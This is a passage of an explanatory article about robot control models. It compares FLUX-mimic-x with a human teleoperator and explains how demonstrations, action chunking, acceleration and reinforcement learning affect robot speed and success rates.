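# FLUX-mimic-x against a human teleoperator: the robot speed tests of November 2026

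## Teleoperation and the measures of a robot's performance

FLUX-mimic-x is a machine-learning model for controlling robots, made by the Swiss company mimic robotics. In tests made public in November 2026, a robot running the model successfully completed 3.08 tasks per minute, while a person steering a robot by remote control completed 1.83. But the person succeeded in 94.7 percent of attempts, compared with 71.2 percent for the model.

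Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance. This works well for rigid parts that always lie in the same place, but badly for cables, seals and foam. In *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026), Black Forest Labs (BFL) says handwork persists in car plants largely because premium carmakers build so many variants that re-engineering a programmed robot cell for each one costs too much. BFL makes the video model that mimic builds on. Such models replace the programming with learning from examples, many of which people supply by controlling robots remotely.

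### The policy and its control cycle

A policy is the trained model that turns camera images and the robot's state into movements. The state consists of readings from the robot's own body, chiefly the positions of its joints. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up for FLUX-mimic, a policy that mimic tested with BMW: two arms, a fixed camera and a camera on each wrist. A cycle begins when the cameras capture the scene. The policy receives the images, the robot's state and a short written description of the task, such as mounting a control unit on a bracket. It then predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of movements computed all at once. The robot's controllers turn each step of the chunk into commands for the motors, the arms move, and the cycle starts again with new images.

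A chunk is a list of actions (a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}), where H is the number of actions and each action is a list of numbers, such as a target position for every joint. Suppose that H is 50 and the robot performs 50 actions a second, so that a chunk lasts one second. If the robot finishes the chunk before using a new image, it works from an old image for that whole second. If the part slips after a tenth of a second, the robot spends the other nine tenths following a plan made before the slip. Shorter chunks reduce the problem, but the policy must then compute more often. In *Habilis-β* (2026), the company Tommoro Robotics cut the computation for each chunk from ten or more steps to two, and used the time saved for shorter chunks and more frequent predictions.

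Latency is the delay between what the cameras see and the robot's response. BFL reports that FLUX-mimic's largest component takes less than 80 milliseconds to run on a single graphics card, and that the whole robot system reacts in 101 milliseconds. A part on a conveyor belt moving at half a metre per second travels about five centimetres in that time. The software from mimic computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, so the arms do not pause between chunks. Latency limits how soon a robot can correct itself, but a policy with very low latency will still be slow if its chunks consist of slow movements.

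The movements come from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task. An operator steers the robot through the task while the system stores the camera images and a record of the robot's movements (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?*, 2026). During training, the model receives the images from one moment of the recording, predicts a chunk, and is then adjusted slightly to bring the prediction closer to what the operator did next. Chisari and colleagues gathered 40,098 recordings with remotely controlled robots, totaling 218.9 hours and averaging just under 20 seconds each. They also gathered 76.8 hours of video from people doing the work by hand in gloves fitted with cameras. Those videos contain no robot movements, so only the part of the model that predicts video could learn from them. Developers now usually fine-tune a general model, training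 it further on data from one robot or task, rather than train a policy from scratch.

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a model trained on images and text, while a video-action model is built on one trained to predict video. π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model. FLUX-mimic is a video-action model, a type that Runway calls a "world action model" in *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026). Images and captions can teach a model what a cable looks like and which box an instruction refers to, but they contain little information about how a cable bends when a gripper pulls it. In *mimic-video* (2026), Pai, Achenbach and colleagues argue that a vision-language-action model must therefore learn physics from robot demonstrations, which are expensive. A video model has already been trained on a great deal of footage of moving things,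 so the demonstrations only have to teach it control. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues build video-action models themselves, and the evidence for their argument is mixed. In Chisari and colleagues' tests, FLUX-mimic clearly beat π0.5 on robots with dexterous hands but only matched its average on robots with two-finger grippers.

### Teleoperation

In teleoperation, a person called the teleoperator controls a robot's movements remotely and in real time. With a leader arm, the operator moves an arm that has the same joints as the robot's, and the robot copies it joint by joint. With hand tracking, cameras follow the operator's hands and software converts their pose into one the robot's fingers or gripper can adopt. The match is always approximate because the robot's fingers or gripper are built differently from human hands. A virtual-reality headset can show the operator the scene while handheld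 controllers steer the arms. In practice, teams mix these methods. Tommoro Robotics used the hand tracking in a Meta Quest headset to steer a robot's upper body, and leader arms from the robot's manufacturer for other recordings.

The choice of teleoperation method affects what a policy can learn. In bilateral teleoperation, forces travel both ways, so the operator feels resistance when the robot presses on something. *Wrench-ACT* (2026) compares policies that command forces directly, with 50 attempts at each of five tasks. Policies trained on bilateral demonstrations succeeded in 76.8 percent of attempts on average, compared with 28.8 percent for policies trained on virtual-reality demonstrations. *Wrench-ACT* attributes the gap to the virtual-reality recordings, which lack forces that the operator applied on purpose, so the policy has no examples of the forces it must command. The gap would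 probably be smaller for tasks that involve little pressing.

A single teleoperation experiment can both collect training data and show what a robot's body can do under human control. In *Teleopit* (2026), an operator used a humanoid robot to grasp a bottle and put it in a box, and succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts. The 96 successes became the training data for two policies, which then succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts, close to the operator's success rate.

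Teleoperation is a slow way to collect training data. *FOMI* (2026) reports 8.4 teleoperated demonstrations per ten minutes, against 17.8 when people recorded the task without a robot. With 25 demonstrations per task, a policy trained on teleoperated demonstrations succeeded 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for one trained on demonstrations recorded without a robot. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same collection time. Half an hour yields about 25 demonstrations with teleoperation or about 50 without a robot, and 50 demonstrations without a robot raised the success rate only to 59.1 percent. By this measure, teleoperation was the better use of the collector's time, provided that a robot was available.

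The results in *TouchBridge* (2026) instead favor recording a person's own hands. A successful teleoperated demonstration took 81.7 seconds on average, including failed tries and the time to reset the scene, while a hand recording took 11.7 seconds. Sixty demonstrations per task therefore took about 82 minutes by teleoperation and 12 minutes by hand. Policies trained on the teleoperated demonstrations succeeded in 77.5 percent of attempts, compared with 72.5 percent for those trained on hand recordings, a small gain for an extra 70 minutes. The teleoperators in the two experiments worked at similar speeds, so the results seem to differ because of how quickly people could record without the robot and how much was lost in transferring those recordings to it.

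A teleoperator is a fairer standard of comparison than a person working by hand, because the teleoperator and the policy can use the same arms and grippers, so a clumsy gripper holds both back. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) made this comparison for moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, with 396 teleoperated runs as the reference. The best of four publicly available policies took about seven times as long per item as the teleoperator. Arkhangelskiy fine-tuned all four with their default settings and did not try to maximize their performance. Even so, a policy that outpaces a teleoperator half a year after these May 2026 results is a marked change, although the tasks and the robot are different.

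Teleoperators are much slower than people using their hands, so a policy can be faster than a teleoperator and still much slower than a worker. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026), two operators with headsets steered a humanoid robot. Fetching a tool took them about 72 seconds, against 4 seconds by hand, and a painting task took 149 seconds, against 47. The operator who knew virtual reality was quicker at both tasks. *RoboDyna* (2026) shows that teleoperation also lowers success rates when timing matters. Twelve participants with a background in robotics tried tasks that required them to predict an object's path. They succeeded 67 percent of the time when they could act on the scene directly, and 27 percent when they had to work through the robot's arms. Across all the tasks in the human trials, they solved 50.2 percent of episodes by teleoperation, against 14 percent for the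 best policy.

### Attempts, success rate and throughput

An attempt is one try at a task, from the start to success, failure or the time limit. A robot that drops a part, picks it up again and places it before the limit has made one attempt, and a successful one. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Press accounts and company announcements often call this rate reliability.

A robot's success rate depends on the time limit as well as on its skill. In the simulated tasks of *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), an attempt that runs past its limit counts as a failure, so a policy can raise its success rate just by moving faster. The rate also depends on luck, more than is apparent from most published comparisons. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on robot policies and found that they typically reported 10 to 20 attempts per condition, with no confidence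 intervals. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between 48 and 85 percent. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points either way takes about 380 attempts.

Throughput is the number of successful tasks completed per minute. If attempts follow one another without a break, then

throughput = 60 × success rate ÷ average seconds per attempt.

Two hypothetical box-packing robots each succeed in 80 percent of attempts, but one takes 10 seconds per attempt and the other takes 40. The faster robot makes 6 attempts a minute and packs 4.8 boxes, while the slower one makes 1.5 attempts and packs 1.2. A factory would need four of the slower robots to replace the faster one, but a table of success rates would not show this difference.

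The average in the formula includes failed attempts, which can take a long time. Suppose that the quick robot's successes take 8 seconds, but each failure runs to a 60-second limit. The average attempt then lasts 18.4 seconds, and throughput falls to 2.6 boxes a minute. Someone who timed only the successes would report 7.5. Both conventions are in use, so a throughput figure means little unless the reader knows whether it includes time spent on failures. Tommoro Robotics counts the tasks completed in an hour of continuous running and divides by the whole hour, failures included. Arkhangelskiy lists a formula for units per hour that averages over finished operations only.

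Even with an agreed way of timing the robots, one number may not be enough to rank policies. In Arkhangelskiy's data, three different policies came first, depending on the measure. Nvidia's GR00T had the highest success rate, 51 percent with a limit of 30 seconds per item. π0.5 was the fastest relative to the human, but its lead over GR00T was too small to separate the two. ACT, a policy from 2023, had the best chance of beating the teleoperator on a single item, about 13 percent. ACT was often quick when things went well but lost a great deal of time otherwise, so whether it came first or third depended on how heavily the measure weighted the bad cases.

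A lead in throughput can come from working faster or failing less, and success rates help separate the two. In an hour of logistics work with a humanoid robot, Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* completed 124 tasks with a success rate of 82.7 percent, while π0.5 completed 19 with a success rate of 19.6 percent. Dividing tasks by success rate gives roughly 150 attempts for *Habilis-β* and 97 for π0.5. *Habilis-β* therefore worked about one and a half times as fast, and the rest of its more than sixfold lead came from failing less. In the November tests, FLUX-mimic-x failed more often than the teleoperator, so its lead in throughput can only have come from working faster.

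## 2025: How a robot can work faster than the people who taught it

At the start of 2025, a policy trained on demonstrations generally worked at the teleoperator's pace or slower. A demonstration stores the robot's position at fixed intervals, often 20 or 50 times a second, so the distance between consecutive positions sets the arm's speed. If the operator moves the gripper half a centimetre in a twentieth of a second, the policy learns to move it at the same ten centimetres a second.

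A policy also learns the operator's hesitations. If the operator stops above a cup for one second to judge the grip, a demonstration recorded 20 times a second will contain 20 nearly identical images, each followed by the same position. A policy that copies well will stop there too, although waiting doesn't help it. Demonstrations contain many such pauses because teleoperators see the scene with a delay and tend to move cautiously.

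*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a policy keeps to the pace of its demonstrations. In five simulated tasks, an ordinary policy completed its successful attempts at 0.97 to 1.08 times the average demonstration speed. A real robot can be slower because it may have to pause while the model computes.

### Selecting demonstrations and replaying them faster

The simplest remedy is to leave out the slow recordings. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, did this in 2025 for a robot that moved parcels between conveyor belts and turned their labels toward a scanner. According to Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, the company discarded slow, missed and failed demonstrations and worked with its teleoperators on a more uniform technique. Training on the selected recordings gave the robot 40 percent more throughput than training on the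 full set, with a third less data. Figure kept recordings in which the operator corrected a mishap that was not the operator's fault.

Selection alone cannot produce a policy faster than the best operator. An engineer can also cut the pauses out of a recording, but some are necessary. For example, the arm has to wait while the gripper closes, and a policy trained without that wait will lift too early.

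Figure also sped up the movements themselves, using a technique it calls "Sport Mode". The robot's control policy outputs 200 actions a second. Software converts a chunk of 200 actions into 160 that follow the same path, and the robot performs them at the usual rate, so one second of movement takes 0.8 seconds. This requires no new training. At a 50 percent speed increase, the robot handled parcels faster than the demonstrators had. At higher speeds, throughput dropped substantially because the movements became imprecise and the robot needed frequent resets.

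An accelerated arm may start to pull back before the gripper's fingers have closed because, as Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* (2026) explains, a gripper has a maximum closing speed. Tracking error, the gap between where the policy sends the arm and where the arm actually is, also grows when the targets come faster than the motors can follow. The cameras then show the arm in positions that are absent from the demonstrations, and the policy's predictions become less reliable. One chunk of actions may send the arm left around an obstacle and the next may send it right, which jerks the arm and increases the error further. Objects also behave differently at higher speeds, and in one of Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues' simulations, a fast arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace.

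Their system, SAIL, has four parts that address these problems:

- **Achievable targets.** Most policies learn the positions that the teleoperator commanded, which the arm did not quite reach. SAIL's policy learns the positions that the arm did reach, and a stiffer motor controller follows them more exactly. When the researchers went back to commanded positions, success on a precise simulated task fell by 55 percent.
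- **Consistent chunks.** The software steers each new chunk to agree with the end of the previous one. It stops doing so when the tracking error is large, since the old plan no longer fits the arm's position.
- **Variable speed.** The robot slows down for intricate movements or when the gripper is about to open or close, and speeds up elsewhere. Without this part, success on precise tasks fell by up to 31 percent.
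- **A speed cap.** The robot carries on with the old chunk while the model computes a new one, and never moves so fast that it runs out of actions.

The cap follows from a short calculation. If a chunk has H actions and the software reserves C of them for joining it to the next chunk, then

shortest time per action = delay ÷ (H − C).

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a chunk of 32 actions and 12 reserved actions, each action must last at least 0.01 seconds. If the demonstrations used 0.05 seconds per action, the robot can move at most five times as fast as the demonstrator. Longer chunks would raise this limit, but the policy would have to predict further ahead, which is harder.

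In simulation, SAIL ran at 1.2 to 4 times demonstration speed, with success rates within five percentage points of the ordinary policy's at normal speed. Simply speeding up the ordinary policy cut its success rate on the precise task from 83 to 55 percent. However, these simulations overstate how well fast movement works, because the researchers removed the limits on the force of the robot's motors.

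They then tested SAIL on real robots against a policy with simple acceleration. Both were set to a nominal five times the demonstration speed, and each made ten attempts per task.

| Task | Successes, simple acceleration | Successes, SAIL | SAIL's speed relative to demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 1 | 4 | 1.8× |
| Wiping a board | 9 | 7 | 3.3× |
| Putting a bowl in an oven | 9 | 10 | 2.5× |
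| Folding a shirt | 1 | 3 | 2.2× |
| Putting fruit on a plate | 6 | 8 | 2.7× |
| Packing rubber chicken breasts | 4 | 9 | 2.3× |
| Serving a peach with two arms | 4 | 7 | 2.4× |

SAIL succeeded in 48 of 70 attempts, compared with 34 for simple acceleration. The speeds in the table cover only successful attempts. The researchers did not run the policy at normal speed on the real robots, so it is unclear how many of SAIL's 22 failures were due to the higher speed rather than to tasks the policy could not do well at any speed. They suspect that SAIL did worse at wiping because its stiff controller could not adapt to steady contact with the board.

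### Computing the next movement in advance

Many robots in 2025 stopped after each chunk to wait for the next. In *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (June 2025), Physical Intelligence gave typical delays of 108 milliseconds for a stationary robot and 139 for a mobile one. Most of the delay came from the model's computation, and the rest from the network and image processing. A robot that moves for half a second and then waits 108 milliseconds stands still for about 18 percent of the time.

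Computing the next chunk during the current one, as mimic's software does, avoids the wait, but the model then works from stale observations. If the arm travels three centimetres during the computation, the new chunk still begins where the arm was when the cameras took the image, so the arm jerks back. Physical Intelligence's real-time chunking fixes the actions that the robot will perform during the computation and has the model fill in the rest to match. This matching raised the computing time from 23 to 48 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100 processor in tests reported in *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

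Tang and colleagues, from MIT, Nvidia and other institutions, found a way to avoid this problem. Press reports in 2026 described their method as letting robots "think ahead". The software already has the actions the robot will perform during the computation, so it can add them to the current position without an extra model. If a joint is at 30 degrees and two movements of 2 degrees are still to come, the policy plans from 34 degrees.

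At first this did not work well, because existing policies relied on the camera images and made little use of the robot's state. The researchers therefore changed the fine-tuning to pair one image with several later states of the robot, each with the actions that followed it in the demonstration. Since the image stayed the same, the policy could predict the right actions only by using the state.

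VLASH forecasts only the robot's own position, so the robot still responds late to a part that moves during the computation. But it responds much sooner than a robot that stops between chunks. In the worst case, a part moves just after the cameras have taken an image, and a stop-and-go robot must finish its computation, carry out the whole chunk and compute again before it can react. If a computation takes L and a chunk takes D, its reaction time is D + 2L, compared with 2L for VLASH. For a half-second chunk on the H100, these are 546 and 46 milliseconds, a ratio of 11.8. MIT News' *Making robots faster by helping them think ahead* (2026) gave a ratio of more than 30. The researchers told Live Science, for *New AI technique helps robots complete tasks twice as fast* (2026), that the higher ratio came from earlier tests with longer chunks and slower hardware.

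Although the robot reacts 11.8 times as fast, removing the wait shortens a task on the H100 by less than 5 percent, because the stop-and-go robot waits only 23 milliseconds for every 500 it spends moving. Yet Tang and colleagues report that tasks went 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Most of that gain must come from a separate step in which they merge neighboring actions into larger ones, much as Figure did. VLASH's contribution was keeping the robot accurate at the higher speed. At double speed, it matched or beat the success rate of the stop-and-go robot at normal speed in sorting and in picking up and placing cubes. Stacking cubes needs more precision, and there the robot stayed accurate only up to 1.5 times normal speed. Each result comes from 20 trials, with up to three attempts per trial.

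Fast reactions matter far more when objects move. In table tennis, the robot returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none with the three other methods, including real-time chunking. In whack-a-mole, it averaged 28.8 hits per round with VLASH, 11.0 with real-time chunking and 3.2 with the stop-and-go method. Roshni Lulla of the Institute for Humane Robotics, who was not involved in the work, told Live Science that quicker reactions do not necessarily make a robot safer, and that she would want to see tests with a person in the room.

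### π∗0.6: learning speed from practice

Selection, acceleration and advance computation all keep roughly the movements the operator chose. A robot can save more time if it finds better movements, such as a grasp that makes a second grip unnecessary. It can do this through reinforcement learning, in which it practices a task, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to good scores.

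In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied the idea to a large vision-language-action model, using a method called Recap (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). The researchers first trained a general model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task. The robot then attempted the task many times, sometimes with a teleoperator stepping in to correct it, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers trained the model again on all the data for the task, and repeated the cycle for some tasks.

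The reward subtracts one point for every time step except the last, which scores zero if the attempt succeeds and brings a large penalty if it fails. At 50 steps a second, a robot that finishes a box 20 seconds sooner scores 1,000 points more. Rushing lowers the score if it makes the attempt fail, because the penalty is larger than the points saved by finishing sooner.

**The value function.** A single score for a whole attempt does not show which actions were good or bad. Physical Intelligence's announcement, also titled *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle. The robot has trouble only when it tries to insert the holder, but the mistake was in the grasp. Recap therefore trains a second, smaller model, the value function, to estimate the score for the rest of the attempt from the current scene. In an attempt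 that is going well, this score is minus the number of steps left. The value function is trained on recorded attempts, where the true score is known. A bad grasp lowers the estimate at once, before the insertion fails.

**The advantage.** The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than the value function had predicted:

advantage = reward over the next N steps + value afterward − value before.

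During practice, N is 50. Suppose that the value function estimates 1,000 steps to completion, a value of −1,000, and that 50 steps later it estimates 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the prediction. If the robot had hesitated and the estimate were still 1,000, the advantage would be −50. An imitation policy learns to copy a pause like this, whereas Recap marks it as a poor action. (The actual system scales the values to between −1 and 0 for each task, which does not affect the logic.)

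The software turns each advantage into a short text label, positive or negative, and adds it to the policy's input. The policy trains on both good and bad actions and learns what each kind looks like. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label. The researchers usually set the threshold for a positive label so that about 40 percent of the practice data qualified. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they raised it so that only about 10 percent qualified, because demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy.

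Recap labels every action a teleoperator takes while correcting the robot as positive, on the assumption that experts correct well. Corrections show the robot how to get out of situations its own mistakes have created, which ordinary demonstrations rarely contain. But they interrupt the work, and Amin and colleagues write that corrections cannot improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. The researchers used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, where the robot had come so close to the expert's pace that corrections were hard to give.

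The paper compares the final policies with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. It shows throughput in charts and gives the changes in its text:

| Task and time limit | Practice data | Change in throughput | Success rate after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Up 50% | Above 90% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt, 500 s | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90%, with about half as many failures |
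| Making a double espresso, 200 s | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Above 90%, with about half as many failures |
| Assembling, labeling and stacking a box, 600 s | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Doubled | About 90% for folding and for labeling |

According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, the espresso success rate also more than doubled. Since the final rate was above 90 percent, failures would have fallen by far more than half, so the two accounts do not fit together well. The box task needed the most practice, and its throughput fell after the first round before doubling in the second. Most of the remaining box failures happened because time ran out, so the success rate depended partly on speed.

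Two further experiments help show where the gains came from. In the first, Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same T-shirt data with two established reinforcement learning methods, and both had much lower throughput than Recap. One, which gives little weight to poor actions instead of labeling them, reached a reasonable success rate but worked slowly. In the second experiment, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it succeeded 97 percent of the time.

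The robots also ran for long periods, including 13 hours of making espresso. They still depended on people to judge attempts, reset the scene and provide corrections. Recap clearly made the robots faster, but the paper's throughput comparisons are between models and include no teleoperator. Physical Intelligence said practice might "eventually" bring superhuman performance.

### Speed as a setting in 2026

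In March 2026, Physical Intelligence claimed that its robot had passed the teleoperator, though only on parts of tasks. Its new method leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network on a compact summary of the model's internal features. *RL Token*, by Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, describes using the method to install screws, fasten zip ties, and plug in Ethernet and power cables. Physical Intelligence reports that a few hours of practice made the most precise stages up to three times as fast, and that the robot could outpace human teleoperation. Tripling the robot's speed over the last centimetre of plugging in a cable may shorten the whole job much less, depending on how long the robot takes to fetch and position the cable.

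In April the company showed that a single general model could match the speed of separately trained specialists. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues trained the model on fast, slow and failed attempts, including the practice data from π∗0.6. Figure had thrown slow recordings away, but they kept them and labeled every recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot runs, they ask the policy for top quality, no mistakes and a duration shorter than about 85 percent of the recordings. Without task-specific fine-tuning, π0.7 performed about as well as the π∗0.6 specialists, and had higher throughput at box building and varied laundry. Performance dropped when the researchers removed either the labels or the practice data, and throughput fell most. Much of the model's speed therefore comes from earlier reinforcement learning, and the labels let it use that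 speed on request.

Flex-π, a video-action model from August 2026, offers a different kind of choice, between quick computation and better predictions. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flex-π*, trained it to predict upcoming camera images, the scene's three-dimensional shape and features that help identify objects, along with the robot's actions. These predictions improve the actions but take time to compute. During training, the researchers randomly hid some visual inputs and varied which predictions the actions could draw on, so the same trained model can run with all, some or none of the predictions.

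When Flex-π computes only actions, it has lower latency than π0.5, and it still outperformed the other policies in Yan and colleagues' tests on a real two-armed robot. Adding all the visual predictions improved its performance further. The researchers reported success rates two to six times those of the other policies. The actions-only mode reduces computing time but doesn't make the arm move faster, so it helps most when objects move or the robot would otherwise have to wait. An arm that is slow because its demonstrations were slow will still need accelerated movements or practice.

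## December 2025 to November 2026: mimic's models built on video

While other developers worked on speed, mimic robotics worked mainly on reducing the hours of teleoperation that every new task requires. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the company grew out of the Soft Robotics Lab at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, and became a spin-off in 2024. It makes hands that fit on conventional robot arms, and the models that control them.

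### mimic-one and recordings of corrections

*mimic-one* (Nava, Montesinos and colleagues, June 2025) described a hand with silicone skin and 16 independent movements, driven by motors through tendons. Operators steered it with motion-capture gloves or an Apple Vision Pro headset. The policy started from a pretrained image model, with no video model, and learned everything about movement from demonstrations. It needed between 1,192 and 2,420 successful demonstrations for each of three tasks.

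The team also recorded corrections on purpose. They trained a first policy and noted how it failed, for example by missing a grasp or holding a part at the wrong angle. An operator then put the robot into one of those failed positions and recorded the recovery.

The final policies put a loaf of bread into a box in 93.3 percent of attempts, placed a bottle in a rack in 75 percent and inserted a battery in 37.5 percent. If every attempt with an error had counted as a failure, the rates would have been 66.7, 41.7 and 12.5 percent. Two-thirds of the battery successes therefore included a mistake that the robot corrected. In a separate test on the bread task, a policy trained without the correction recordings succeeded at most 56.7 percent of the time, so the recordings seem to have helped a great deal.

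Nava and colleagues named two limits that shaped the company's later work. Demonstrations took a lot of operator time on specialized hardware, and a policy that imitates people could not outperform the teleoperator. The models that followed addressed the first limit.

### How mimic-video works

In December 2025, Pai and colleagues introduced mimic-video, which joins a pretrained video model to a smaller network called the action decoder. The video model predicts how the scene will change if the task goes well. The decoder works out which robot movements would produce that change, a problem known as inverse dynamics. For instance, if the video model predicts that a hand will move five centimetres toward a package, the decoder has to output the arm positions that move it there.

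Both networks use flow matching, a way of generating data by gradually removing noise. In training, the software takes a recorded example, such as a chunk of actions, and mixes it with random numbers:

mixture = (1 − τ) × data + τ × noise.

The number τ runs from 0, which is clean data, to 1, which is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and some context, and learns to predict the direction from data to noise:

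velocity = noise − data.

Suppose a recorded joint position is 0.6 and the random number is −0.4. Halfway, at τ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.1 and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.6 = −1. Going back from τ = 0.5 to 0 means subtracting half the velocity, which gives 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, the recorded position. When the robot is working, there is no recording to start from, so the software begins with pure noise and follows the predicted velocity back to τ = 0. Because many recordings could have produced the same mixture, the network can only learn their average velocity, so the software takes several small steps and makes a new prediction at each one.

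The video model in mimic-video is Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2, which has two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It works on compressed video and takes as input five recent frames, a written instruction, and noise in place of the next 56 frames, which cover about 11 seconds. Removing all the noise would produce a watchable video of the robot doing the task, but doing this for every chunk would take far too long.

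Pai and colleagues avoid most of that work by using the video model's intermediate features, which are the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next. These numbers describe the scene in a more processed form with each layer. The software runs the video model only as far as the 19th layer and gives the resulting features to the action decoder, which combines them with the robot's state and turns noise into a chunk of actions. On the company's own robots, a chunk contains 45 actions and lasts three seconds.

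Training has two stages. The researchers first fine-tune the video model on footage of robots, so that its predictions fit the robot and the workplace. They then freeze its parameters and train the decoder from scratch on demonstrations. Only the second stage needs recordings of the robot's movements.

In simulation, the best single setting was to remove no noise before taking the features, although one would expect a clearer prediction of the future to give better movements. With this setting, the video model makes one pass over pure noise, and the decoder uses the features from that pass.

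Pai and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a finished prediction can contain errors, which the decoder may follow closely because it learned from real footage. The second is that the network's features contain less about motion as the noise disappears. Early on, the network has to represent where everything in the scene is heading, but near the end the video is almost complete and the network has little left to change. When the researchers replaced the predictions with real footage of what happened next, the decoder's errors were smallest at about τ = 0.4 and rose sharply toward τ = 0. Since real footage contains no prediction errors, this supports the second explanation.

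The result complicates the company's account that the video model plans and the decoder only translates. Pure noise contains no information about the future, so the video model can at best predict an average of all the plausible futures from it. If the robot could pick up a package equally well with either hand, that average does not determine which hand it will use. The decoder, which also generates its output from noise, must then make part of the choice itself.

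Another experiment tested how much translation limits the robot. The researchers gave the decoder features from expert footage of the task instead of predicted video. The robot succeeded almost every time, even when the video model had never been fine-tuned on robot footage. It succeeded less often with predicted video, but fine-tuning the video model improved the results. Most remaining failures in that simulation therefore came from poor video predictions, which suggested that a better video model would improve the robot's performance.

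### What the mimic-video experiments measured

To find out whether video training was responsible for the results, Pai and colleagues built a vision-language-action model similar to π0.5. It used a three-billion-parameter model trained on images and text, an action decoder like mimic-video's, and the same robot data. This allowed a fairly direct comparison between training on video and training on images and text. But their version lacked the large set of robot demonstrations that Physical Intelligence had used to train π0.5, so the comparison did not show whether mimic-video outperformed π0.5 itself.

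In SIMPLER, a simulation designed to resemble a real robot's workplace, mimic-video succeeded in 46.9 percent of attempts on average and the π0.5-style model in 35.4 percent, though the π0.5-style model was better at stacking blocks. Choosing a separate noise level for each task raised mimic-video's average to 56.3 percent, but a user would have to run tests first to find the right levels. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, mimic-video averaged 93.9 percent and the π0.5-style model 85.9 percent. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that started from a model already trained on many robots, reached 96.9 percent.

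The real-robot tests used two arms with mimic's hands. In one task, the robot picked up a package, passed it from one hand to the other and put it on a moving conveyor belt. In the other, it put a measuring tape into a box and moved the box to the belt. The decoder learned the package task from 512 demonstrations totaling 1 hour 33 minutes and the tape task from 480 totaling 2 hours 14 minutes. The video model had been trained on 200 hours of robot footage. Each policy attempted each task 54 times.

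| Policy | Cameras | Measuring tape | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small single-task policy | Fixed camera | 11.0% | 30.0% |
| π0.5-style model | Fixed camera | 22.2% | 60.7% |
| Small single-task policy | Fixed and wrist cameras | 42.6% | 74.1% |
| mimic-video | Fixed camera | 72.2% | 92.6% |

The hands often block the fixed camera's view during a grasp, and wrist cameras helped the small policy considerably. Yet mimic-video did better than every other policy without using wrist cameras itself. Pai and colleagues added the π0.5-style row after the December version, for the peer-reviewed version of 2026. With 54 attempts per task, the gap of 50 percentage points on the measuring tape is much too large to be luck.

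The claim of tenfold sample efficiency comes from LIBERO, where each task has 50 demonstrations. The researchers trained decoders on progressively fewer of them. With five demonstrations per task, or 10 percent of the data, mimic-video matched the best success rate that the π0.5-style model reached with any amount of data. With one demonstration per task, it succeeded 77 percent of the time.

This is good evidence, but for a narrower claim than "ten times less robot data" suggests. It comes from simulation and counts only the demonstrations used to train the decoder. The video model had been fine-tuned separately on footage from LIBERO. Training mimic-video also takes more computation. Pai and colleagues report that one training update takes about 3.8 quadrillion operations for mimic-video and 55 trillion for the π0.5-style model, a ratio of almost 70. They say that mimic-video learns in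 half as many updates, so it would still need about 35 times the computation. For a company that pays people to steer robots, needing fewer demonstrations may well justify the extra computation.

The computation also made mimic-video slow to respond. Producing one chunk took 1.3 seconds on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, and 470 milliseconds on an H200, a data-center processor. Because each chunk lasted three seconds, the robot could keep moving while the next one was computed, but a part that slipped could go unnoticed for more than a second.

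### FLUX 3 and Self-Flow

In July 2026, mimic and BFL announced FLUX-mimic, which replaced Cosmos-Predict2 with an early version of FLUX 3. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* describes FLUX 3 as one model for images, video and sound, trained on all three together. According to BFL, video took more than 95 percent of the computation. The company reports tens of millions of hours of general training footage, whereas Chisari and colleagues report millions. Both accounts include hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects.

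BFL has used two approaches to get from video to robot control. One is to add action prediction to FLUX 3 itself. When BFL tried this in a large training run, human ratings of the model's videos initially fell by up to 10 percent but recovered after 3,500 training steps. The other approach, used in FLUX-mimic, is to attach a specialized part to FLUX 3, which serves as the backbone, or large pretrained part, of the combined model.

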